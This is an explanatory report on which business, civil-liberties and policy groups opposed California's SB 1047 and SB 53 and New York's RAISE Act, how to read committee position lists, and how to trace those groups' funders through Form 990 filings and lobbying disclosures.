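# Who funds the free-speech and tech-policy groups that fought state AI bills, and what the money shows

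## The groups, the bills and what "independent" means

Since 2024, legislators in several US states have written frontier AI bills, which put safety, reporting or liability duties on the few companies that develop the largest ("frontier") AI models. A much larger group has criticized the bills, including AI companies, the trade associations they fund, free-market research institutes, and civil-liberties groups that defend free speech. Some of these critics take money from technology companies or libertarian foundations, and supporters of the bills have often attributed the opposition to industry money. When New York's governor signed that state's bill, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for regulation of large technology companies, celebrated a win over "big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs", meaning political committees that may spend without limit on elections.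 Whether money explains a group's position is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between groups.

### The three bills

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, shaped the dispute over state AI bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed, covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, as well as some expensive modified versions. It required a developer, before training such a model, to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included testing for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor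 every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, ignored whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not cite free speech as a reason, so the veto is not evidence that the speech argument persuaded him.

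Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put its recommendations into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047. The bill keeps the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. All developers above the computing threshold must issue a short report with each new model and tell the state about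 critical safety incidents within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It sets no safety standard of its own and has no ban on releasing models, and late amendments removed a requirement for outside audits.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exists in two quite different versions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). But she made her approval conditional on changes, objecting that the bill imposed broad duties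 "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The March 2026 amendments remodeled the act on SB 53. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and requires nearly the same published frameworks and reports. It is stricter in places, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay towards its costs. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce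 RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

Because of all this redrafting, a criticism should be judged against the version its author had read. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a statement by one of the trade associations that fought the bill, attacked a duty to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a "Frontier Model Division". The version that passed had dropped that division and instead required companies to send the Attorney General a statement signed by a senior officer. The complaint was based on an earlier version, so a reader who compares it only with the final text will wrongly think it was invented.

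### Other AI laws that raised free-speech objections

States have also passed many AI laws that have little to do with frontier models, and several of them raise sharper speech questions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists the ten state AI measures it most dislikes and puts frontier-model safety in a separate category from laws on algorithmic bias, pricing, mental-health care and the labelling of AI-made content. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), which Built In ranks with SB 53 among the most notable state AI laws, restricts building or using AI systems for certain purposes, whatever the size of the model.

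Deepfake laws restrict what people may publish. The satire site The Babylon Bee sued California over its rules on election deepfakes and won in the district court. The state appealed, and Weaver (2026), in *Brief of Professor Russell L. Weaver as Amicus Curiae*, urged the appeals court to uphold the ruling. Chatbot laws regulate conversations with users, who are often young. California's latest ones require AI companies to guard against teen suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

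A free-speech group has an obvious reason to fight a law on political satire, whether or not it takes industry money. Its record on such laws is weak evidence of its position on SB 1047 or SB 53, but people who say a group "fought state AI bills" often don't distinguish between the two kinds of legislation.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of frontier AI bills make three free-speech arguments. The first is that a ban on distributing model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model produces its output, is censorship, because weights resemble software code, which courts have treated as speech in a line of cases that began in the 1990s. Chamber of Progress made this argument when it called SB 1047 a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it is published. The second is that the text and images a model generates are protected expression, so a state that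 controls the model is controlling speech. The third is that requiring a company to publish information about its products compels it to speak, which brings in the First Amendment, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. The argument about weights applied most strongly to SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, which could stop a release. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mostly require disclosure, so critics are left with the argument about compelled speech.

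The strength of that argument depends on which of three tests a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what a speaker must say, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive. Laws regulating commercial speech face an easier test, from *Central Hudson*, which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, allows required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have been narrowing the lenient test, and that laws requiring a company to make judgments are harder to defend than laws requiring it to disclose facts. The federal appeals court that covers California blocked a state law that made online services report on the risks their products posed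 to children, because the law required them to give opinions.

SB 53 is hard to classify. The summary of catastrophic risk it requires is partly a judgment, which counts against the law. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and describes its own practice, and the same appeals court has suggested that a state may require companies to disclose policies they already have.

### The kinds of organisation

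Most of the critics fall into three classes under US tax law, and each class tends to be funded differently. A trade association, usually tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6), is funded mainly by dues from companies and advances their common interests. One example is Tech:NYC, which urged Hochul to veto RAISE and represents Google and Meta, according to the National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025). Another is Chamber of Progress, which calls the companies that fund it "corporate partners."

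A charity under section 501(c)(3) relies on tax-deductible donations and foundation grants. It may lobby only within limits and may not campaign for candidates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which began with free speech on university campuses, are both charities. An advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) may lobby as much as it likes for its cause, but its donors can't deduct their donations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of SB 1047's sponsors, is a 501(c)(4).

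"Institute" is only a name. Most policy institutes are charities that publish research and are funded by donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and companies, in widely varying proportions. Disclosure rules differ by type of organisation and determine how much of this funding an outsider can see.

Super PACs differ from all of these groups because they spend on elections. Leading the Future, which is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, made Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, its first target. Its spending is good evidence that some people in the industry wanted to punish him for the bill, but it isn't evidence of why a charity took the view it did.

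### What "industry-funded" can mean

People who call a group industry-funded may be making any of three claims. The strongest is donor influence, meaning that the group took or changed its position because of money it had received or hoped to receive. This can happen without an order from the donor. A director who drops a critical paragraph, or decides to say nothing, because a grant is up for renewal has also been influenced.

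Donor selection is a different mechanism, in which funders look for groups that already hold the views they like and pay them to do more of the same. Suppose a foundation supports ten institutes that all distrusted regulation long before anyone proposed an AI bill, and none would change what it says for a grant. Legislators would still hear ten critics, when they might have heard only three without the foundation's money.

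The remaining possibility is that the money neither shaped the group's position nor went to the group because of it. For example, a company might sponsor a conference or pay for work on encryption, while the group formed its view of frontier models for other reasons.

SB 1047 contained a useful definition of independence. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models whose members had to be free of direct and indirect outside influence, could not take instructions from anyone, and could not hold a financial interest in an entity the board regulated. The rule on influence covers members' conduct, while the rule on financial interests would have excluded even a person whose interest had never affected their conduct.

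A group that lets donors influence its positions has acted improperly and is not independent in any useful sense. Under donor selection, where funders back a group for views it already holds, the group's reasoning is independent, but it owes its prominence partly to its funders. A group whose funding is unrelated to its views is independent in both respects, although a large enough donor may still tempt it to change them. Trade associations fit these categories badly because they don't promise to be independent of their members. Independence matters mainly for charities and institutes, which ask the public to treat their views as disinterested.

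None of this settles whether a position is correct. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI had a strong interest of its own in the outcome, but Judge Jesus Bernal wrote that it could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", even as he refused in March 2026 to suspend the law. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

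Commitment to free speech doesn't predict a single answer either. The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, filed a brief in the same case arguing for more transparency, as its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains. In Lawfare, writers who disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy agreed that the First Amendment case against it was "quite weak". *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), had found a First Amendment violation likely. Two years later AEI published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), in which John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point. The two AEI pieces have different authors and concern different kinds of law, so they need not conflict.

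A group's funding matters more when readers can't check its claims themselves. Anyone can check an argument about prior restraint against the bill and the case law, whoever paid for it. But Chamber of Progress also said that passing RAISE would amount to "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. That is a forecast, which readers can't confirm from the statute. They have to take it partly on trust, so they have good reason to ask who funds the group.

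## Checking which groups opposed which bills

Before asking who paid for a group's opposition to a bill, a reader should check that the group opposed it. This is fairly easy in California, where committee staff publish an analysis of each bill before a hearing and list at the end the groups that have filed a position. The lists show business associations opposing both SB 1047 and SB 53. EFF asked for changes to SB 1047 and isn't on the SB 53 list, and FIRE is on neither list.

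### How a group registers a position

Most groups register their position on a bill by letter. In a typical example, the software trade association SIIA signed a letter with other organizations in May 2024 (SIIA, 2024). The letter's heading gives the bill number, the word "oppose", the version the signatories had read (as amended on 30 April) and the hearing date.

Groups can also state a position at hearings. At the June 2024 hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, who had two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position. Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, calls this "me, too testimony" in another CalMatters transcript. Because this testimony doesn't include a group's reasons, the group's letter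 is usually the better source.

Staff sort the positions under up to four headings: "support," "oppose," "oppose unless amended," and "support if amended." A group under "oppose unless amended" opposes the current bill but will drop its opposition if the author makes certain changes. A group under "support if amended" has not registered opposition but won't support the bill until the author makes changes.

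The analyses of SB 1047 and SB 53 have no heading for neutral groups, so a group that drops its opposition may no longer be listed. The California Chamber of Commerce made such a change in 2024, when it removed its opposition to a pesticide bill after amendments in June and became "Neutral", according to its end-of-year report (CalChamber, 2024).

The two middle labels can mislead anyone who doesn't read the letters. EFF (2024) headed its letter on SB 1047 "support if amended", but it suggested refocusing the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. That would have removed most of the safety duties the bill was meant to impose, so a defender of SB 1047 could fairly call EFF a serious critic. Three trade associations registered "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, but they asked for changes such as a 60-day period to correct violations and stronger protection for trade secrets,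 which would have left a disclosure law in place. EFF's amendment was more drastic than theirs, even though its label was friendlier. The label is still good evidence of what a group asked legislators to do, and EFF did not ask them to reject SB 1047.

### The lists for SB 1047

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) heard the bill on 2 April 2024. Its analysis lists nine opponents, all business associations, including CalChamber, Chamber of Progress, the Association of National Advertisers and TechNet, which represents technology companies. No civil-liberties group or free-market institute is on the list. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill but praised one part of it, CalCompute.

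EFF is missing from the April list, although it had stated its position in a letter to this committee's chair a week earlier, on 26 March. The analysis gives that same date for its last check of web links, so the letter may have come too late. Staff may also have left EFF out because the analysis has headings only for support and opposition.

By 18 June the bill had passed the Senate, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) printed a longer list. It has 19 names under "opposition" and two more, BSA the Software Alliance and California Life Sciences, under "oppose unless amended". EFF and Oakland Privacy, a California privacy group, are under "support if amended". FIRE and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) are not listed under any heading.

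The 19 opponents are again businesses and their associations, but they may not have decided independently to oppose the bill. They include the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, none of which has an obvious stake in how companies train frontier models. CalChamber wrote to the committee on behalf of a coalition, and many of these names probably come from its letter. The number of listed opponents is therefore a poor measure of how widely people objected to a bill.

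The lists can also understate opposition. Neither includes Google, Meta or OpenAI, but Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, later named all three among the companies that opposed the bill and lobbied the governor's office to kill it. A company can let its trade association write to the committee while it lobbies privately.

### What the June list can't show

Groups filed their June positions on a version of the bill that was about to change. The committee's analysis describes the bill as the committee's amendments would change it, and those amendments removed a procedure that let developers certify in advance that a model had no dangerous capabilities. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that Wiener heavily amended the bill again on 15 August, removing the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by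 48 votes to 16.

These changes dealt with some of EFF's complaints, such as the threat of criminal penalties for developers whose safety certifications turned out to be wrong, but not all of them. EFF had also objected on privacy grounds to the rules for companies that rent out large computing clusters, and the digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the final bill still regulated those companies. We therefore can't determine EFF's view of the August text just by comparing it with a letter from March.

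Other organizations did respond to the new version. The coalition still "strongly" opposed the bill and wrote that no amount of fine-tuning could fix it, in a leaflet for Assembly members dated 23 August (CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, 2024). Anthropic, a developer of frontier models, became more supportive. Its chief executive told Newsom on 21 August that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

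EFF's registered position was "support if amended" in June 2024, but its position when the bill passed is not established. The floor analyses, which staff write for the whole house before a vote, are the place to look for a change. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* has entries for analyses dated 21, 23 and 28 August and 10 October 2024. Without them, the claim about EFF's position should specify June 2024.

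### The list for SB 53

Legislators narrowed SB 53 several times, and it drew less opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing of 11 September 2025 lists five groups under "opposition": Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and a "Business Software Association". CalChamber, TechNet, the Insights Association and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) registered "oppose unless amended". All nine are business groups. EFF, FIRE and the ACLU do not appear anywhere on the list.

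The supporters include Anthropic and Oakland Privacy. Oakland Privacy had registered "support if amended" on SB 1047 and then backed the narrower bill outright, so a group that uses that label may well be willing to support a revised bill. EFF also used the label in 2024, but its absence a year later doesn't show whether it was satisfied.

Staff warned in the analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote a joint letter that discusses the 5 September text, so their position was up to date. But the list alone doesn't show which version Chamber of Progress had read. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had also analyzed the 8 July version of SB 53 that month, and comparing the two lists would show which groups had changed their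 entries in between.

The entry for "Business Software Association" looks odd. This is probably BSA the Software Alliance, which had registered "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047. If so, the group opposed a much milder bill more strongly than it had opposed SB 1047. It may have had reasons for this, or the entry may be one of those that staff had warned about.

The analysis's opening summary names only Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as outright opponents. The other three appear only in the full list at the end.

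The table gives the registered positions of the main groups. "Not listed" means only that the name is absent from that analysis.

| Group | SB 1047, Senate Judiciary, April 2024 | SB 1047, Assembly Privacy, June 2024 | SB 53, Assembly Privacy, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Not listed | Support if amended | Not listed |
| FIRE | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| ACLU | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
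| Oakland Privacy | Not listed | Support if amended | Support |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| CalChamber | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| CCIA | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| SIIA | Oppose | Oppose | Not listed |
| BSA the Software Alliance | Not listed | Oppose unless amended | Oppose (probably the same group) |
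| Consumer Technology Association | Not listed | Oppose | Oppose |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Not listed | Oppose | Oppose |
| R Street Institute | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| NetChoice | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Mozilla | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| Future of Life Institute | Support | Not listed | Support |

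Funding might help explain Chamber of Progress's steady record of opposition. EFF has a conditional position on one bill. FIRE has no registered position on either bill, so an argument that donors bought its opposition would have to rely on something it said or did outside these committees.

### Letters, blog posts and other states

Some groups marked "not listed" did criticize SB 1047 in writing, but they addressed their letters to people other than the committee, and analyses don't automatically list the senders of such letters. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* went to Wiener and the whole legislature. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, and its co-signers sent their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) to the governor.

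A group that writes to the governor asking for a veto opposes the bill, even if no committee recorded its name. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that work on open-source software or AI, took a milder position in August. They told Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible AI development but had "concerns" about the bill as written and saw room to improve it. Listing them as opponents would overstate what they wrote.

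Blog posts are harder to classify. A post may explain a group's reasons better than any letter to a committee, but its author often doesn't ask legislators for anything or say which version of the bill they had read. A post is good evidence of what a group thinks, but weaker evidence that the group tried to stop a bill.

The California lists also don't show which groups opposed bills in other states. Chamber of Progress and Tech:NYC both publicly attacked New York's RAISE Act, so it is safe to count them as opponents of the version the legislature passed in 2025. It is unclear whether EFF, FIRE or the ACLU took a position on RAISE or on Utah's HB 286, a 2026 frontier AI bill. Recording them as having "no position" would be wrong, because that entry should mean that someone searched for a position and found none.

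### How people misread the record

A group's position may still be quoted after the bill has changed. EFF's March letter, for example, is still easy to find, although legislators rewrote the bill twice after June. Anthropic's case is more confusing. Consumer Watchdog wrote after the veto that Anthropic, like Google and Meta, had opposed SB 1047 "in the end" and lobbied against it. That is hard to reconcile with the company's letter of 21 August. Anthropic may have changed its mind in the five weeks before the veto, but the letter is its own statement, and Consumer Watchdog's sentence may well reflect the company's earlier criticism. The word "support" in THE Journal's headline slightly overstates Anthropic's position in the other direction, since its chief executive also wrote that the company was "not certain" of its assessment.

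A group's absence from the list doesn't show whether it objected to a bill. The ACLU, for example, filed nothing on SB 53. A group that files nothing may have no view, may have no staff to spare, or may have spoken to the bill's author in private.

A group's absence from a list of supporters does not necessarily mean it withdrew its support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, supported SB 1047 in April 2024, was missing from the June list, and supported SB 53 the following year. Four other supporters also dropped off between April and June, including a council of ironworkers' unions that later backed SB 53. All five may have withdrawn their support, but it is more likely that some of them never wrote to the second committee.

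The other common mistake is to count opposition to a different AI bill, such as one on deepfakes, as opposition to a frontier AI bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in April 2024 that dozens of AI bills were moving through the legislature. One of them, AB 2930, would have required companies to assess automated tools used to make important decisions about people, to help prevent discrimination. Another, SB 942, required labels on AI-generated content and tools to detect it. If an article says a group "opposed California's AI bill", the reader needs to find the bill number and then check the list for that bill.

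A search for the right senator and committee can still turn up the wrong bill. Two weeks after the Assembly privacy committee's June hearing, Wiener appeared before it again with SB 961, which would have required new cars to warn drivers who were speeding. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) shows more than a dozen people coming forward to support that bill.

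## Finding a group's funders in public records

US law requires nonprofits to publish how much money they take in, but rarely who gave it. Most names have to come from the funders' own disclosures, either the tax returns of foundations or the gifts that companies choose to publish.

### The group's own website

A donor page or annual report is the quickest place to start. EFF's *Annual Reports and Financial Information* links to its latest annual report, its donor policy and its Form 990, the yearly public tax return of a US nonprofit. The page also has audited accounts for every fiscal year from 2009–10 to 2024–25. Audited accounts give reliable totals, because an outside accountant has checked them, but they seldom name donors. Annual reports often do, sometimes grouping them by the size of their gifts, such as "$100,000 and above".

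No general rule requires a group to publish a donor list, and a group that publishes one can leave donors out. A list is good evidence that the companies on it gave money, but a company missing from it may have given too. Groups also edit their donor pages, so finding out who funded a group when it criticized SB 1047 requires a copy of the page from 2024, which the Internet Archive may have.

### The group's tax return

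Nonprofits, including charities and trade associations, must file the full Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, if they have at least $200,000 in yearly receipts or $500,000 in assets, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). A group must supply copies on request or post them online, and it must keep its three most recent returns open to inspection at its office, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Free databases such as ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer hold most of these returns.

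The revenue page separates contributions from fees and investment income, so it shows whether a group depends on gifts. Schedule C gives total lobbying spending but doesn't break it down by bill. Schedule R lists related organizations, such as a charity's 501(c)(4) arm. Related groups generally can't file one combined return, so a reader who checks only the charity's return can miss money that went to its affiliate.

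A charity must give the IRS each large donor's name, address and contribution amount on Schedule B, but it may remove the names and addresses from the public copy, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). The amounts stay in unless they would clearly identify the donor. A reader might learn that one donor gave $1 million and another gave $600,000, but nothing else about either.

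Many gifts don't appear even as anonymous amounts. The basic threshold for listing a donor is $5,000 a year. But for a charity that gets at least a third of its support from the public, under a test explained below, the threshold is $5,000 or 2% of that year's contributions, whichever is higher. In the IRS's example, a charity that took in $700,000 needn't list a donor who gave $11,000, because 2% is $14,000. A technology company could give $300,000 every year to a charity with $20 million in annual contributions and never appear on the schedule, because the cutoff would be $400,000.

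Trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups disclose even less. Under a federal rule of May 2020, they write "N/A" in place of contributors' names, including in the copy they send to the IRS, though they must keep the names and produce them if asked. The IRS first made this change in 2018 without the required public comment period, and a federal court in Montana struck it down in July 2019, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Treasury and IRS Finalize Donor Disclosure Rollback*. The agency then reissued it as a regulation, saying it didn't need the names to administer the tax code, as Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) reports. Much of an association's income may also be missing from Schedule B, because the schedule covers contributions, and dues that pay for services to members can count as fees.

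A group's original application for tax exemption is also worth requesting, because the names of any contributors listed in it are public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. The application is most useful for a young group, whose founding funders may still be its main ones.

### The funders' returns

The funder's tax return is usually a better source than the recipient's. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, file Form 990-PF, which lists the recipient and amount of every grant they paid. The public copy of a foundation's Schedule B also names the foundation's own contributors. Public charities that make grants list the larger ones on Schedule I of Form 990. A full-text search of returns for the recipient's name can find both kinds of grant.

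Foundations often list a grant's purpose only as "general support". Such a grant shows that a foundation backed the group, but not that the foundation wanted work on AI.

Public records don't link a grant from a donor-advised fund to the original donor. The donor opens an account at a sponsoring charity, pays money in and takes the tax deduction at once. Later the donor recommends a grant, and the sponsor, which now legally owns the money, pays it. DonorsTrust is a sponsor that serves conservative and libertarian donors. If one of them uses it to send $1 million to a policy institute, DonorsTrust's Form 990 lists the institute and the amount, and the institute can truthfully name DonorsTrust as its donor. The public copy of DonorsTrust's own Schedule B lists large contributions but omits the donors' names, and nothing in it links a contribution to a later grant.

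If the account belongs to a private foundation, the foundation's Form 990-PF must list its payment to DonorsTrust, but not the final recipient. If a foundation pays DonorsTrust $1 million in March and an institute receives $1 million from DonorsTrust in May, the amounts and dates suggest a link, but many other accounts could have supplied the money. Without other evidence, an investigator can describe the grant only as "money from an unknown donor through DonorsTrust". Using a donor-advised fund doesn't prove that a donor wanted to hide. Donors of all political views use these funds, often for the tax timing or to avoid paperwork.

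Fiscal sponsorship causes a similar problem. A project without its own tax-exempt status receives gifts through an established charity, and its finances are not shown separately on the charity's tax return. In April 2026 the Treasury announced plans to require more reporting on these arrangements and on government grants, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updates on Efforts to Improve Nonprofit Transparency* (2026), but it gave few details and had not yet proposed regulations.

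### Why company gifts are harder to trace

A foundation has to publish its grants, but a company's tax return is confidential, and no general federal rule makes a company publish its gifts to nonprofits. Some companies give through their own foundations, which must file Form 990-PF. A company can also pay a group directly, through a donation, conference sponsorship, membership fee or research contract, and its name doesn't have to appear in any public return. Executives may also give personally. A search of Form 990-PF filings that finds no company grants therefore doesn't show that the group takes no company money.

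Some large companies, including Google and Microsoft, publish lists of the trade associations they belong to, often after pressure from shareholders. These lists can confirm a connection that an association's website leaves out. But each company decides how large a payment must be to be listed, whether to give amounts, and whether to include charities and institutes, so a company may fund a group that doesn't appear on its list.

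### State lobbying reports

California requires organizations that employ lobbyists to report every quarter what they spent and which bills they lobbied on. These reports are a good way to find companies that lobbied on SB 1047 but don't appear on the committee lists. They don't show which side a company took or how much it spent on each bill, and they generally don't name an association's funders.

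New York requires more disclosure. Under its Lobbying Act, as amended in 2016, an organization must name each source that gave it more than $2,500 if it spends more than $15,000 a year on lobbying in the state and that spending is at least 3% of its total expenditure. These disclosures can reveal company money behind a trade association that fought the RAISE Act.

The rule exempts 501(c)(3) charities, so it can't reveal the donors of EFF, FIRE or most policy institutes. The 3% condition also favors national organizations. An association that spends $10 million a year nationwide could spend $290,000 lobbying in New York without having to name any source, while a local group with a much smaller budget would have to report if it spent the same amount.

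Arizona requires a group that spends more than $50,000 on statewide campaign media to disclose the original source of donations above $5,000, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Federal Court Upholds Landmark Campaign Finance Transparency Law in Arizona*. The rule applies even when the money passes through intermediaries, but it covers only election advertising. A similar rule for lobbying would address the donor-advised fund problem, because groups would have to name the original donor instead of the fund's sponsor.

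### Measuring reliance on large donors

Schedule A of Form 990 gives a rough measure of how far a charity relies on large donors, even when their names are secret. A charity uses it to show that it has enough public support not to be classed as a private foundation. Usually, at least a third of its support over five years must have come from the government, the general public and other public charities, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025).

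When a charity adds up its public support, it can count each donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support. It treats a donor's close relatives and the companies the donor controls as the same donor. Anything above the cap is excess, and the charity enters the total excess on line 5 of Part II. The calculation is:

public support percentage = (contributions − excess) ÷ total support × 100

A hypothetical charity received $100 million in support over five years, all from contributions. The cap is $2 million per donor. One donor gave $10 million, another gave $3 million, and nobody else gave more than $2 million.

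| Source | Five-year gifts | Counted as public support | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Donor B | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Everyone else | $87 million | $87 million | $0 |
| Total | $100 million | $91 million | $9 million |

Public support is therefore 91%. This includes the first $2 million from each of Donors A and B, who together gave 13% of the money. A high score doesn't mean that the money came from small donors, since fifty donors who gave $2 million each would produce a score of 100%.

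The excess is more useful as a limit on the size of the largest donor. No capped donor can have exceeded the cap by more than the total excess, so none gave this charity more than $11 million (the $9 million excess plus the $2 million cap), or 11% of its support. The excess doesn't show how many large donors there were, because one donor who gave $11 million would produce the same excess as three who gave $5 million each. The total from donors above the cap is their number times the cap, plus the excess. In the IRS's sample table, six donors above a $12,000 cap gave $199,000 in all, which is six times $12,000 plus the $127,000 excess. Those six supplied about 33% of the imaginary charity's support, while the excess is 21% of it.

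The percentage can also fall for reasons unrelated to donors, because total support includes investment income. If $10 million of the $100 million had come from investments, with the two large gifts unchanged, public support would be 81%. The excess on line 5 is therefore more reliable than the percentage.

A large gift made through a donor-advised fund can avoid the 2% cap, because the cap doesn't apply to gifts from another publicly supported charity and the fund's sponsor may qualify as one. If Donor A's $10 million came through such a sponsor, all of it would count as public support, because the sponsor is legally the giver. The excess would drop to $1 million and public support would rise to 99%. A reader would then calculate that no donor had given more than $3 million, even though one person had recommended $10 million in grants. The IRS said in 2017 that it was considering a rule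 to attribute such grants to the original donor, but the 2025 instructions still exempt gifts from publicly supported charities.

Charities may also leave out "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts from disinterested people. They must list the amounts in Part VI, so line 5 can exclude gifts that appear there. Trade associations don't file Schedule A, so this method works only for charities, and some charities use a different test in Part III.

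### The dispute over donor privacy

The courts have limited governments' power to demand donors' names. California used to require charities that raised money in the state to give its Attorney General the complete Schedule B donor list they had sent to the IRS. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement 6–3. It applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a demand for donors' names to be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. The state had to show why it needed every charity's list when it had less intrusive alternatives, such as asking for one charity's list during an investigation.

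California had collected the donor lists for its own use and was supposed to keep them confidential, so *Bonta* removed nothing from the public record. But the ruling does make it riskier for a state to require charities to publish their donors.

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, has challenged the federal requirement that charities report large donors to the IRS. The trial court held that exacting scrutiny applied, according to FIRE's *Buckeye Institute v. Internal Revenue Service*, and the IRS appealed. On 25 November 2026 a divided Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the requirement, reasoning that Congress has the power to oversee the tax deductions it grants (Beihl, 2026, *In Free Speech v. Dark Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors*). In 2023 the lower court judge had refused to rule for either side without a trial, according to The Buckeye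 Institute's timeline, so Beihl's statement that the lower court agreed with Buckeye is too simple.

Buckeye can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in April 2026 the justices held unanimously in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that demands for donor information must pass heightened scrutiny. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation filed its own suit in July to end the collection of donors' names (Cohn, 2026, *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists*). The public copy of Schedule B will omit those names either way, because the law forbids the IRS to release them, but a win for Buckeye could also stop the IRS from receiving them.

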